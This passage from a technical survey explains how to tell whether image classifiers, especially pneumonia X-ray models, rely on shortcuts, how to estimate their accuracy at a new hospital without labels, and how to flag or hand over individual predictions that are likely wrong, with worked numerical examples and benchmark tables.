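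They also developed a more general test, which repeatedly trains the model on small made-up tasks and checks whether it treats two inputs alike when they represent the same underlying situation, and differently when they don't. They applied this test to the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time, but on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. It tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which its original training didn't require it to tell apart.

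These scores are hard to interpret, though. A transformer with no training on Othello scored at least as high as the trained one on both measures (0.71 and 0.84). When both transformers had to learn which player had more pieces on the board, the trained one reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%. The trained transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board that the test didn't measure.

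Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits to the design of the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so the transformer had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues represented the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions they gave the model. To find out what it had learned, they measured how well a linear formula could recover a quantity from the network's internal values, where an $R^2$ of 1 means perfect recovery.

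With 100 past positions, they could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the force was almost perfect (0.999) and the ellipse less so. The reason is that over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees only $r_t$ and $r_{t-1}$ therefore needs the acceleration, whereas one that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue it.

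The ellipse-fitting model made better predictions, so choosing by accuracy would have selected the model with the poorer representation of force. This could matter if a collision knocked a planet onto a new orbit. The ellipse-fitting model would still be using positions from the old orbit, while the force-based model should recover after two steps. Liu and colleagues also suspect that a model needs the underlying mechanism to handle radically new situations, but they did not test this.

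### Is explanation necessary?

DeGrave and colleagues argue that nobody should use a medical model without an explanation of what it relies on, because a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body (front to back or back to front) almost as well on external images as on familiar ones. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both the training hospital and the test hospital, a detector could use sex as a shortcut and still do well in the test. It would then do worse at a hospital where the pattern was different.

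The opposing view is that testing a model's behaviour enough makes explanation unnecessary. Vafa and colleagues chose to test behaviour because the internals of large models are hard to understand and may not show how a model will act on new data. Liu and colleagues recovered a quantity from a network's internal values, but that doesn't prove that the network uses it. The people who missed the planted shortcuts had been shown explanations. Zech and colleagues, who call heatmaps inexact, recommend testing on data from a varied collection of hospitals, which would probably include some hospitals where sex and COVID-19 are unrelated.

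Testing seems better than studying what a model relies on for estimating how often it fails under present conditions. The hospital can measure the failure rate on a large labelled sample of its own X-rays, whether or not anyone understands the model. But it may later buy new scanners or change its markers, and it can't collect X-rays from a scanner it doesn't have yet. To judge which changes are likely to matter, it needs some idea of what the model relies on.

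That idea can also come from other sources than a map. Zech and colleagues got theirs from the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals, and a radiographer who knows how the hospital marks its X-rays might guess the feature straight away. Either way, the team still has to test the idea by changing the feature and measuring the effect, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers. If the classifier's outputs stay the same, the map or the guess was probably wrong.

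## Estimating accuracy in a new setting without labels

Even if the hospital's team knows which shortcuts its pneumonia classifier relies on, it can't say how many mistakes the classifier will make at a second hospital. The second hospital often has plenty of X-rays but no labels yet, because radiologists' time is expensive or the diagnoses arrive months later. The team then has to estimate the classifier's accuracy there using only the classifier, the first hospital's labelled X-rays and the second hospital's unlabelled ones.

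### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Suppose the classifier classifies 100 X-rays from the second hospital. The true diagnoses might match 90 of its answers, or only 40. The images, answers and confidence scores are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only these must return the same estimate. An estimate of 65% would be off by 25 points in either case, and any other estimate would be off by more in one of them. Collecting more unlabelled images wouldn't show which case is true.

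Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a method can work out any classifier's accuracy without labels only under assumptions that also determine how likely each label is for each input. Suppose two classifiers disagree about one X-ray and agree about all the others. The more accurate one must be right about that X-ray. A method that could measure any classifier's accuracy without labels could therefore be used to diagnose every patient, by repeating this comparison for each X-ray.

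An assumption about the kind of shift can make it possible to estimate accuracy without labels, but the unlabelled data may fit several assumptions equally well. Suppose half of the patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 20% of the others, which makes it 85% accurate. At the second hospital it flags 27% of patients. Under label shift, it still flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the rest, so 10% of patients must have pneumonia and the accuracy is 81%. If instead flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely to have pneumonia as they were at the first hospital, a simple form of covariate shift, the accuracy is 87%.

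### A bound with a term nobody can measure

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on the error in a new setting. It applies to every model $f$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$, such as all networks with a given design, and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R_Q(f)\ \le\ R_P(f)+\tfrac12\,\hat d+4\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+\lambda$$

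- $R_P(f)$ is the model's error at the first hospital, which the team can estimate with a held-out test.
- $\hat d$ measures how different the two hospitals' images are. For any two models in the family, one compares how often they disagree at each hospital, and $\hat d$ is twice the largest gap. The team can approximate it by training a suitable classifier to tell the two hospitals' images apart. It is near 0 if the classifier can only guess and reaches 2 if it separates them perfectly.
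- The square root allows for sampling error with $m$ unlabelled images from each hospital. $V$ is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way.
- $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $R_P(h)+R_Q(h)$ for any single model $h$ in the family.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model with the smallest combined error. At the second hospital, $f$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there exceeds their rate at the first hospital by at most half the divergence. At the first hospital, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

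The team can't measure $\lambda$, because $R_Q(h)$ requires labels from the second hospital. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that $\lambda$ can be large even if the images look alike and no case has changed its label. In a version of the paper's example, the cases are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and every model labels the numbers below some cut-off positive and the rest negative. The old setting contains the odd numbers, all negative, and the new one contains the even numbers, all positive. The two sets are spread so similarly that half the divergence is only 0.2 percentage points. But a model trained on the odd numbers labels everything negative, so it gets every even number wrong. No cut-off works well for both sets, and $\lambda$ is 1.

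The measurable terms are also often too large to be useful. With 10,000 images from each hospital and $\delta$ at 5%, the sampling term is 57 points for a family with a VC dimension of ten, and it passes 100 points at a VC dimension of about 30, far below that of any modern network. Half the divergence would also be close to 100 points for images like those of Zech and colleagues, since a network could tell their hospitals apart almost perfectly. The bound is more useful for explaining why models fail. A model can fail because the new images differ from the old ones or because no single model fits both hospitals, and unlabelled images can reveal only the first problem.

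### Training data and weights alone

Earlier researchers tried to predict accuracy using only the training data and the trained network's weights. They measured the network's complexity, or how clearly its layers separate the classes, and used the result to predict the gap between its accuracy on training examples and on new ones from the same source, or to put an upper bound on that gap. Garg and colleagues note that the bounds generally remained far above the true error. One reason is that a bound covering every network of a given size must also cover one that has memorised its training examples.

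*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes later measures as effective in controlled settings but not designed for distribution shift. These measures can't solve the hospital's problem because they are calculated from the training data and weights, so their values are the same for every hospital even though the model's accuracy varies.

### Estimates from confidence scores

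The methods that people use in practice give an estimate without a guarantee. The simplest is the average confidence on the new images, which equals the accuracy if the scores are calibrated there. According to *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), it is usually too optimistic, but the change in confidence between two settings is more informative. The method called difference of confidences subtracts the fall in average confidence from the old accuracy:

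$$\hat a_Q=a_P-(\bar c_P-\bar c_Q)$$

Here $a_P$ is the accuracy on the old data, and $\bar c_P$ and $\bar c_Q$ are the average confidence scores on the old and new data. The method assumes that the model is equally overconfident in both settings. (The formula that Garg and colleagues print for it has the sign reversed, so a team that copied it would get a higher accuracy whenever confidence fell.)

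Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), first finds a threshold $t$ such that the share of old images with a confidence score $c(x)$ above $t$ equals the accuracy on them. The estimate is the share of the $n$ new images above the same threshold:

$$\hat a_Q=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[c(x_j)>t\big]$$

Suppose the classifier was right about eight of ten X-rays from the first hospital, and its confidence scores were 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. ATC needs a threshold that eight of these scores exceed, such as 0.75. On ten X-rays from the second hospital, the scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.55. Six are above 0.75, so ATC estimates 60% accuracy. The average score fell from 0.868 to 0.786, so difference of confidences subtracts 8.2 percentage points from the original 80% and estimates about 72%.

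ATC's estimate is correct when the share of scores below the threshold matches the share of mistakes, even if the low-scoring answers aren't the wrong ones. A shortcut can break this match. Suppose the classifier relies on a marker that the first hospital used mainly for pneumonia patients, and the second hospital puts a similar marker on every X-ray. The classifier labels all ten X-rays "pneumonia", with scores from 0.91 to 0.99. All ten scores pass the threshold, so ATC estimates 100% accuracy. If only three of the patients have pneumonia, the true accuracy is 30%.

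ATC can still estimate accuracy well when a model uses a shortcut. Garg and colleagues analyse a simple model with one reliable feature and one shortcut. Mistakes and low scores both occur only when the two features conflict. If conflicts become more common in the new setting, mistakes and low scores therefore increase together, and ATC's estimate stays accurate. But the reliable feature must be as strong as before. If the second hospital's patients had less visible pneumonia, ATC could overestimate the accuracy.

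On real data, the method did well when the shift was mild. Garg and colleagues found that its estimates for natural variants of ImageNet were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 5.8 for difference of confidences. This version of ATC measured confidence by the entropy of the output, after calibration on the old data. When the classes stayed the same but included kinds of animals or objects missing from the training data, its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets. The hospital equivalent would be a form of pneumonia absent from the first hospital's data.

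### Agreement between models

Accuracy on shifted data often follows a straight line against accuracy on familiar data, but fitting that line requires labels from the new setting. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way round this for neural networks. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When the accuracies lay close to a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks lay close to almost the same line:

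$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_Q)\approx u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_P)+v$$

The team can therefore train several networks, measure the agreement of every pair on the old and new images, fit $u$ and $v$, and apply them to a network's old accuracy. For ImageNet-V2, the remade test set, Baek and colleagues' agreement line had $u=0.972$ and $v=-0.274$. ResNet-152 was 78.3% accurate on the original photos, so the line predicts

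$$\Phi(0.972\times0.782-0.274)\approx 68.7\%$$

on the new ones, where its actual accuracy was 67.0%. A refined version, which also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new data, was off by between 0.3 and 3.9 points on average on eight shifts with a clear line. The networks can even be saved copies from different stages of one training run, though the estimates are then slightly worse.

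The team can check the method by seeing how well the agreement rates fit a line. On the tumour dataset Camelyon17, where the accuracies don't follow a line, a line explained only 23% of the variance in the agreement rates. The method's estimates there were off by 5.5 points on average, although the other methods in the comparison did worse.

The check can't rule out a failure. If every label at the second hospital were reversed, accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%, but the agreement rates would stay the same. More realistically, networks trained on the same X-rays may all learn the same shortcut and agree on the same wrong answers. The link between the two lines has also been observed in neural networks but not proved, and Baek and colleagues found that the lines don't match for other types of model.

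### Matching answers to the expected labels

A warning sign in the marker example is that the classifier never answers "no pneumonia". *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) describes a method that uses such signs, called confidence optimal transport. It takes a set of labels in the same proportions as at the first hospital and matches them to the new images as cheaply as possible. With $p(x_j)$ for the probabilities that the model gives to each class, and each label written as a list with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere, the estimated error is

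$$\hat e_Q=\min_{\pi}\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big\lVert p(x_j)-y_{\pi(j)}\big\rVert_\infty$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of matching labels to images, and the double bars stand for the largest difference in any class.

If half of the first hospital's patients had pneumonia, the method assigns five labels of each kind to the ten X-rays with markers. It must therefore give a "no pneumonia" label to five of the confident "pneumonia" answers, each of which adds more than 0.9 to the total mismatch. That total is 4.80 for the ten X-rays, so the estimated error is 48% and the estimated accuracy is 52%. The table compares the four methods on both sets of ten X-rays, assuming that the answers in the first set were evenly split.

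| Method | Ten ordinary new X-rays | Ten X-rays with markers (true accuracy 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 79% | 96% |
| Difference of confidences | 72% | 89% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 60% | 100% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 79% | 52% |

However, the method assumes that the mix of diagnoses hasn't changed. If all ten patients with markers really had pneumonia, the classifier would be 100% accurate, but the estimate would still be 52%. The estimate is never higher than average confidence, which helps in practice because overestimates are more common than underestimates. An earlier paper on the method, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), describes it as based mostly on heuristics and empirical observations. A variant applies a threshold to the matching costs, much as ATC does to confidence scores.

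### Ten methods on 29 datasets

Papers that propose such methods tend to test them on a few datasets, with different models each time. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods on the same 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Besides those above, the ten include methods that measure how often answers change when an image is slightly altered, or how far apart the network places the classes. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues ranked its $n$ models by a method's score and by true accuracy, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

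$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. A rank correlation of 1 means the method orders the models correctly, and −1 means it reverses the order.

| Dataset | What is different about the test data | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 | 0.980 |
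| ImageNet-V2 | A remade test set | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.357 |
| FMoW | Years and regions | 0.964 | 0.172 | 0.859 | 0.681 |
| iWildCam | Camera locations | 0.669 | 0.341 | 0.508 | 0.190 |
| Camelyon17 | A new hospital | 0.296 | −0.506 | −0.637 | 0.796 |
| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | 0.219 | 0.825 | 0.473 | −0.960 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Only women who are ill | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 | −0.786 |

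Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7. Agreement passed on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19, optimal transport with a threshold on 18, and difference of confidences on 5. Nine of the ten methods passed on CIFAR-10-C, a dataset of corrupted photos. Earlier papers relied heavily on such photos, which made the methods look more dependable than they are on natural shifts.

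On Camelyon17, the networks ranked highest by agreement tended to be the least accurate. A plausible explanation is that some networks give the same answer for nearly every image from the new hospital. They would agree with each other almost perfectly and still be right only half the time. Optimal transport would penalise them because the dataset has about as many images with tumours as without. But without labels, a team wouldn't know to trust optimal transport on Camelyon17 and agreement on FMoW.

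The CheXpert result should be read differently because its test group, 661 images of women who are ill, could not be assembled without knowing the diagnoses. A hospital will therefore never have to estimate accuracy on such a group without labels. Since every image shows an ill patient, a model's accuracy is the share of images it flags as ill. Optimal transport assumes the usual mix of ill and healthy patients, so it penalises the models that flag the most images, which are the most accurate ones here. The same happens with the waterbirds. ATC's correlation of 0.052 means its ranking was no better than random.

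Yu and colleagues suspect that shortcuts cause the failures on groups like these. In a dataset of faces, for example, models learn to associate blond hair with women and then confidently label blond men as not blond. To test this explanation, the researchers ran five methods separately on each category of the picture dataset PACS. These groups also contain a single class but have no strong shortcut, and the average correlation stayed between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports the explanation, although PACS has seven classes and the failed tests had two. For the hospital, an estimate could therefore be accurate across all patients but badly wrong for those the model misjudges because of a shortcut.

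### When the ranking is right but the estimate is wrong

Rank correlation ignores how far off the estimates are, which is what matters to a hospital with only one finished classifier. If three classifiers are 60%, 70% and 80% accurate, and a method estimates 90%, 92% and 95%, its rank correlation is 1 even though its estimates are 30, 22 and 15 points too high. Difference of confidences seems to have a similar problem on ImageNet-V2. Its rank correlation was 0.958 in ODP-Bench, but Baek and colleagues, who used other models, found that its estimates for the same dataset were off by 11.5 points on average.

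A high correlation can mislead even when the goal is only to choose between classifiers, because it may come mostly from separating good models from bad ones. In one test by Yu and colleagues, ATC had a rank correlation of 0.952 across all the models but only 0.455 among those it ranked highest. A team comparing retrained copies with nearly equal accuracy has the harder task of ranking similar models.

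Some methods produce a score instead of an estimate of accuracy. Deng and colleagues recommend the nuclear norm, which is high when a model's predictions are confident and cover all the classes. It tracked accuracy better than the other scores they tested, but a team would need labelled data from several shifted settings to convert it into an accuracy percentage. It may also be less dependable than their results suggest, since its rank correlation with accuracy in ODP-Bench was 0.934 on CIFAR-10-C but 0.260 on ImageNet-V2.

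### Overlap and outside models

Single estimates tend to be too high when the shift is large, which is when a mistake matters most. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, therefore calculate an upper limit on the error, building on earlier work by Rosenfeld and Garg. The team trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the classifier on the old images and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. If the critic can disagree a lot on the new images without contradicting the old ones, the old data leave much room for the classifier to be wrong. The limit is

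$$R_Q(f)\ \le\ \hat R_P(f)+\hat\Delta+\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}}$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the critic's rate of disagreement on the new images minus its rate on the old ones, and $n_P$ and $n_Q$ are the numbers of images. With 10,000 images from each hospital, the square root is only 2.7 points. If the classifier has an error rate of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old images and 15% of the new ones, the error at the second hospital is at most about 26%.

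Mishra and Liu count only disagreements outside the region where old and new images overlap, which lowers the limit on error in practice. In exchange, they assume that within the overlap the classifier is wrong no more often on new images than on old ones. They also assume that the correct labelling rule is the same in both settings, which sets $\lambda$ to zero, and that outside the overlap the true labels are at least as favourable to the classifier as the critic is. For X-rays the overlap may be too small to help, because a network can easily tell hospitals apart.

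*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, which estimates a classifier's accuracy with the help of a general image model such as CLIP. FRAP rescales the general model's confidence to match the classifier's and combines the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. It then measures how well the classifier's predictions match the combination and applies a threshold in the same way as ATC. The general model has to have learned something about the task and make different mistakes from the classifier. That may be a reasonable assumption for photos of animals, but a model trained on web images may have learned little about pneumonia, and none of the test datasets was medical.

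Across 18 tests, FRAP with CLIP was off by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for optimal transport with a threshold and about 8.5 for ATC. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP with random predictions, the average error rose to only 8.1 points, so CLIP's outside knowledge accounts for a modest part of FRAP's accuracy. A method's error also depends heavily on the models it is tested on. In their tests, ATC was off by 12 to 13 points on natural variants of CIFAR-10, where Garg and colleagues had reported about three. Li, Zhao and colleagues included networks from different stages of training, which may explain some of the gap.

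Other recent methods try to extract more information from the model's own outputs. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates confidence separately for each class, so that a common class doesn't distort the scores of a rare one, and estimates the F1 score and AUC as well as accuracy. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw outputs, before the network converts them to probabilities, and learns from the old labelled data which regions of the output space tend to contain correct predictions. Both methods assume that the relationship between outputs and correctness at the first hospital still holds at the second. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) instead trains an evaluator to estimate performance from measured differences between the old and new data, which can work only if the new shift resembles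 those the evaluator was trained on.

### Compared with labelling a few X-rays

A small labelled sample can estimate accuracy about as well as a label-free method. If the classifier is right for 90% of patients at the second hospital, an estimate from 14 randomly chosen and correctly labelled X-rays will be off by about 6.6 percentage points on average, roughly the same as FRAP on its benchmarks. If it is right for 80%, the same average error requires about 25 X-rays. Reducing the average error to two points requires about 140 labels at 90% accuracy and 250 at 80%. Unlike the label-free methods, a random sample requires no assumption about the shift, and the team can calculate the estimate's margin of error.

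Label-free estimates make more sense when even a few dozen labels can't be obtained, or when a developer needs to decide which of many hospitals to check first. A sharp fall in the estimate is a good reason to collect labels. A high estimate is weaker evidence that the model is accurate, because the classifier in the marker example would receive a high estimate even at a hospital where it is wrong about most patients.

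## Flagging individual predictions that are likely to be wrong

Even an exact accuracy estimate doesn't show which of the pneumonia classifier's answers are wrong, so a radiologist would have to reread every X-ray to find the mistakes. Scoring each prediction can shorten this work if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

### Answering some cases and handing over the rest

In selective prediction, the classifier answers only if its score for a case reaches a threshold, and otherwise a person decides. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. For $n$ cases, a classifier $f$, a score $g$ and a threshold $\tau$,

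$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1[g(x_i)\ge\tau],\qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\ne y_i]\,\mathbf 1[g(x_i)\ge\tau]}{\sum_i\mathbf 1[g(x_i)\ge\tau]}$$

Suppose the classifier makes these ten predictions:

| Score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

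Three thresholds then give the following results:

| Threshold | Cases answered | Mistakes among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.92 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. Risk usually falls as the threshold rises, but in this example it goes back up at 0.92 because the confident mistake at 0.93 is one of only four remaining answers. A perfect score would rank all three mistakes last, so the selective risk at 70% coverage would be zero.

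Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, prefer to count undetected mistakes as a share of all cases, including those handed over. By that measure the two higher thresholds are equal, each with one undetected mistake in ten cases, though the highest gives the radiologist three more X-rays to read.

The best threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with having a human read the case. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits the optimal rule to Chow, who published it in 1970. If a mistake is ten times as bad as having a radiologist read the case, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 90%. The hospital needs calibrated scores to apply this rule directly. If it just wants to hand over 30% of cases, only the order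 of the scores matters.

### Calibration, ranking and unfamiliar inputs

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into $B$ groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group by its size $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

For example, if 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 but are right 80% of the time, and the other 40 have a confidence of 0.7 but are right 75% of the time, the ECE is $0.6\times10+0.4\times5=8$ percentage points.

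A different property, how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. The ten predictions above contain 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the right answer has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUC is 16/21, or about 0.76.

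A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have an AUC of 0.5. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and a model gives every X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.1, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but any threshold either accepts all 1,000 predictions or flags them all. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) mentions this kind of model as a reason not to rely on ECE alone.

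Correcting the calibration often does nothing for the ranking. The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and a difference $z$ between the raw outputs, the confidence becomes

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|/T}}$$

Differences of 3 and 1 give confidences of 0.95 and 0.73 at $T=1$, and 0.82 and 0.62 at $T=2$. The order is the same for any $T$, so at a given coverage the radiologist gets the same X-rays. With more than two classes, the order can change a little. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025), temperature scaling on a dataset with 100 classes reduced the ECE but hardly improved the risk–coverage curve.

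Calibration can affect the ranking if it differs between classes. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined models for 25 clinical conditions. Where calibration was poor for patients who had the condition, rejecting low-confidence cases helped less and sometimes made performance worse. Suppose "pneumonia" answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 60% of the time, and "no pneumonia" answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 95% of the time. A threshold of 0.85 would keep the "pneumonia" answers and reject the more reliable "no pneumonia" ones. Correcting the confidence scores separately for each class might fix this, but Rabanser and Papernot cite a study in which such methods consistently worsened the ranking.

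Out-of-distribution detection instead aims to recognise inputs unlike the training data, which are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. Suppose the classifier makes 10 mistakes on 100 X-rays from a familiar scanner and 15 on 100 from a new one. A detector that perfectly recognises X-rays from the new scanner would flag all 100 of them, including the 85 the classifier got right, and miss all 10 mistakes on X-rays from the familiar one. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticises papers that claim to detect a classifier's failures but test only whether a score recognises outliers. The two tasks coincide when the correct answer isn't among the model's options. For example, neither "pneumonia" nor "no pneumonia" is a useful answer for an X-ray of a knee.

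### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is the **highest class probability**, which the classifier already computes. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv set a threshold on this score for ImageNet, and the classifier answered only the photos that scored above it, which were 60% of the total. The true class was missing from its five best guesses for only 2% of these. When a network is very confident, many of its probabilities can be so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, and they can no longer be ranked. For one network that Jaeger and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, computing the probabilities with 64 bits instead of the usual 32 raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.95.

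An **ensemble** averages the predictions of several retrained networks, which can lower confidence where they disagree. Suppose one network gives two X-rays a pneumonia probability of 0.95, while four others give 0.95 for the first and 0.55 for the second. The averages are 0.95 and 0.63, so a person reviews the second X-ray first. Unlike temperature scaling, averaging can change how cases rank by confidence. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less compute to train, runs a single network many times with different parts randomly switched off.

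**Distance from the training data** compares the network's internal values $z$ for a new image with their average $\mu$ in training, usually for the nearest class. The Mahalanobis distance is

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the values normally vary. A deviation of 5 counts as large for a value that usually varies by 1, but as small for one that varies by 10. This suits inputs of a completely new kind. It is less suited to a faint pneumonia on an otherwise ordinary X-ray, which may be hard to diagnose without being far from anything in the training set.

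A **learned probe** is a small extra model that predicts from the network's internal values whether an answer is right. It needs examples of right and wrong answers to train on. (One can also ask a language model how sure it is, which raises problems of its own.)

### How the scores do on shifted data

Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of such methods under distribution shift. They corrupted test photos in 16 ways at five strengths and measured calibration on each version. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across versions, in percentage points.

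| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling, tuned on ordinary photos, worked well on mildly corrupted photos but much less well on severely corrupted ones. Ensembles performed best as corruption increased, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. On advertising data, however, an ensemble was calibrated no better than a single network at the upper quartile, and temperature scaling was worse than no correction.

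Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a score finds the mistakes, so Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields directly on that task. They used the average selective risk over all thresholds, where lower is better. These are some results for ordinary image networks:

| Score | Camelyon17, familiar hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital | iWildCam, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
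| Highest class probability | 1.0% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| The same with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.7% | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| ConfidNet, a learned probe | 0.5% | 13.2% | 14.4% |
| Network trained with an option to abstain | 0.4% | 21.8% | 8.9% |

The two specialised scores did best at the familiar hospitals, but neither remained best on both kinds of new data. Across the whole study, the highest class probability, with or without dropout, was best or close to best except when the new inputs belonged to classes missing from training. With a transformer as the classifier, Mahalanobis distance likewise did worse than the highest class probability at the new hospital (9.5% against 6.3%) but better when the test included digits that the classifier had not been trained to recognise (12.4% against 14.7%).

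Small differences in this ranking shouldn't count for much. Traub and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later argued that average selective risk gives a few very confident mistakes too much weight. When they instead measured undetected mistakes as a share of all cases, the top three scores changed on five of six ordinary test sets.

The score is only partly responsible for the jump from 1.0% to 14.3%, because the classifier also makes more mistakes at the new hospital. Rabanser and Papernot allow for this by comparing each risk–coverage curve with the best possible curve for a classifier of the same accuracy. The gap between the curves still widened as the shift grew, both on corrupted photos and on Camelyon17. Handing over the low-scoring cases therefore removes a smaller share of the avoidable risk as the shift grows and the classifier makes more mistakes.

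### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the true answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the basic recipe:

1. Take $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training, and give each the score $s_i=1-p(\text{true label})$, which is high when the model is badly wrong.
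2. Choose a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$, and let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score.
3. For a new case, include every label whose probability is at least $1-\hat q$.

Suppose a team uses nine X-rays and tolerates a failure rate of 10%. In step 2, the team picks the ninth smallest score, which is the largest. If that score is 0.80, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.20. An X-ray with a pneumonia probability of 0.9 gets the set {pneumonia}. An X-ray with a pneumonia probability of 0.7 gets both labels, so a radiologist has to decide.

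The guarantee follows from the ranks of the scores. If the new X-ray comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The set misses the true label only if the new score is the largest, which has a probability of 1 in 10. The guarantee holds for any model, though a bad one will produce sets too large to be useful. It requires only exchangeability, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes as meaning that the distribution of the examples doesn't depend on their order.

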